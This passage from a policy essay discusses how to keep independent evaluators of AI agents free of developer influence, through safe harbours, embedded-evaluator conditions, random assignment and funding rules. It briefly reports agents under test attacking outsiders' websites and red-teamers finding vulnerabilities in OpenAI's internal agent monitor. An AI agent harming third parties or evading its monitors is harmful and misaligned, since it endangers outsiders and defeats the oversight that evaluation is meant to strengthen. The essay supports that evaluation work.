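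That would remove the threat to a tester's ordinary accounts. But the developer could still end free credits or leave the tester off the list for its next model, so a tester that depends on those would still have a reason to go easy on the developer. The promise also binds only the developer that makes it. If an agent under test attacked someone else's website, as several did in 2026, the website's owner could still sue the tester.

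If the developer alone decides who is acting in "good faith", it can withdraw protection from a tester whose results it dislikes. A legislature could write a better rule that protects anyone who uses invented data, keeps agents away from outsiders and reports flaws privately first. A court would then decide whether the tester had met those conditions.

### What ordinary accounts can't show

With paid accounts and a safe harbour, testers can do most of the testing that buyers of agents need. They can run the imitation-clinic tests on the same product customers get, on a date the developer doesn't know. A developer that dislikes its score loses a customer but can't stop the testing.

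Testers without inside access can't tell whether an attack worked because the model followed a hidden instruction or because another part of the product failed even though the model didn't follow it. They also can't test new versions before release or find out whether the company noticed the attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their findings less rigorous.

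Testers can find some weaknesses only if they have inside access. In October 2026 METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and they could not have attempted this with a customer account. METR published the result even though it relies on free access from OpenAI. That is mildly reassuring, but any reports that evaluators had softened or dropped would be much harder to find.

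Testers with a legal right to deeper access wouldn't have to please the developer to be let in again. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes a draft EU rule under which evaluations for the European Commission could extend to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the computers that run it and any access the developer's own staff have. The rule covers the Commission's own evaluations of general-purpose models, so an independent programme that tests finished agents would gain little from it directly.

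### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. This arrangement makes the evaluators especially dependent on the company's goodwill.

The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluators. The letter sets five conditions:

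- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- **Variety.** Each company hosts several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- **Publication.** Evaluators can release their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as privacy or security.
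- **Protection from retaliation.** Companies don't sue evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can be confident of keeping their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own highly privileged staff see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and others.

The letter covers money, lawsuits and publication well. It covers future jobs only through a general duty to disclose and reduce conflicts, even though people who share an office with a company's engineers for months are likely to hear about vacancies. Gray Swan, which sells private testing to developers, would probably fail the first condition.

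The early agreements meet only some of these conditions. In October six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. If the developer decides what is sensitive, it could remove an embarrassing passage on security grounds, and readers could not check whether the redaction was justified.

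OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI could narrow its offer because no law required it to give assessors access.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), from the research group GovAI, recommends settling access rights in a contract before a review begins, so that a developer can't restrict them once evaluators find something worrying. It also recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. Apollo Research, which has a commercial interest in these arrangements, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they may achieve little if the findings barely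 influence a company's decisions.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Randomly assigning testers to developers has the strongest evidence behind it, from audit reforms in Gujarat and Italy. It gives testers less reason to score a developer leniently in order to win the next contract. It does less to stop leniency aimed at getting a job, because an engineer can still hope to be hired by whichever developer they are assigned to test.

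The evidence for fixed multi-year funding is only indirect, because the set fee in Gujarat was one of several changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, because developers currently run their own evaluations or select the firms that do. Such a body could sign three-year contracts that allow it to drop testers for careless work but not for unwelcome results. The risk to independence would then come from the body's own funders.

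Nobody seems to have tested donor caps on AI evaluators. If Transluce had capped gifts from any one developer's employees at 10% of its revenue in 2025, that revenue would have fallen by roughly 24%. Anthropic employees gave $32 of every $100 it received, and it could have kept only about $7.60 of that, which is 10% of the reduced total. A cap would also need to count former employees, large shareholders and free credits, or donors could easily get around it.

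A right to publish also lacks experimental evidence, but it costs little and outsiders can check whether a developer respects it. The contract could give the developer 14 days to request redactions, let the tester decide on them, and send disputes to an outside arbitrator. The published report should mark and explain each redaction. Developers would have much less to redact from tests on ordinary accounts, because testers would see only what a paying customer could see.

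Cooling-off periods would temporarily bar staff from testing a former employer's products, or from joining a developer after testing its products. Journals' rules on disclosing recent ties show that other fields take such ties seriously, but disclosure is a weaker measure than a ban and isn't evidence of how well a ban would work. Cooling-off periods could also shrink an already small pool of testers, since many people who know how to attack an agent learned to do it at an AI company. Assigning them to a different developer's products for two years would waste less of their skill than excluding them from testing altogether.

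Barring staff from leaving to work for a developer is harder to justify unless the programme pays them while they wait. If five of its 25 staff left each year and it paid each of them for six months, at the budgeted $250,000 per person a year, this would cost $625,000, or about 5% of the $12 million budget. The programme could save most of that money by applying the rule only to people who choose the attacks or approve the scores.
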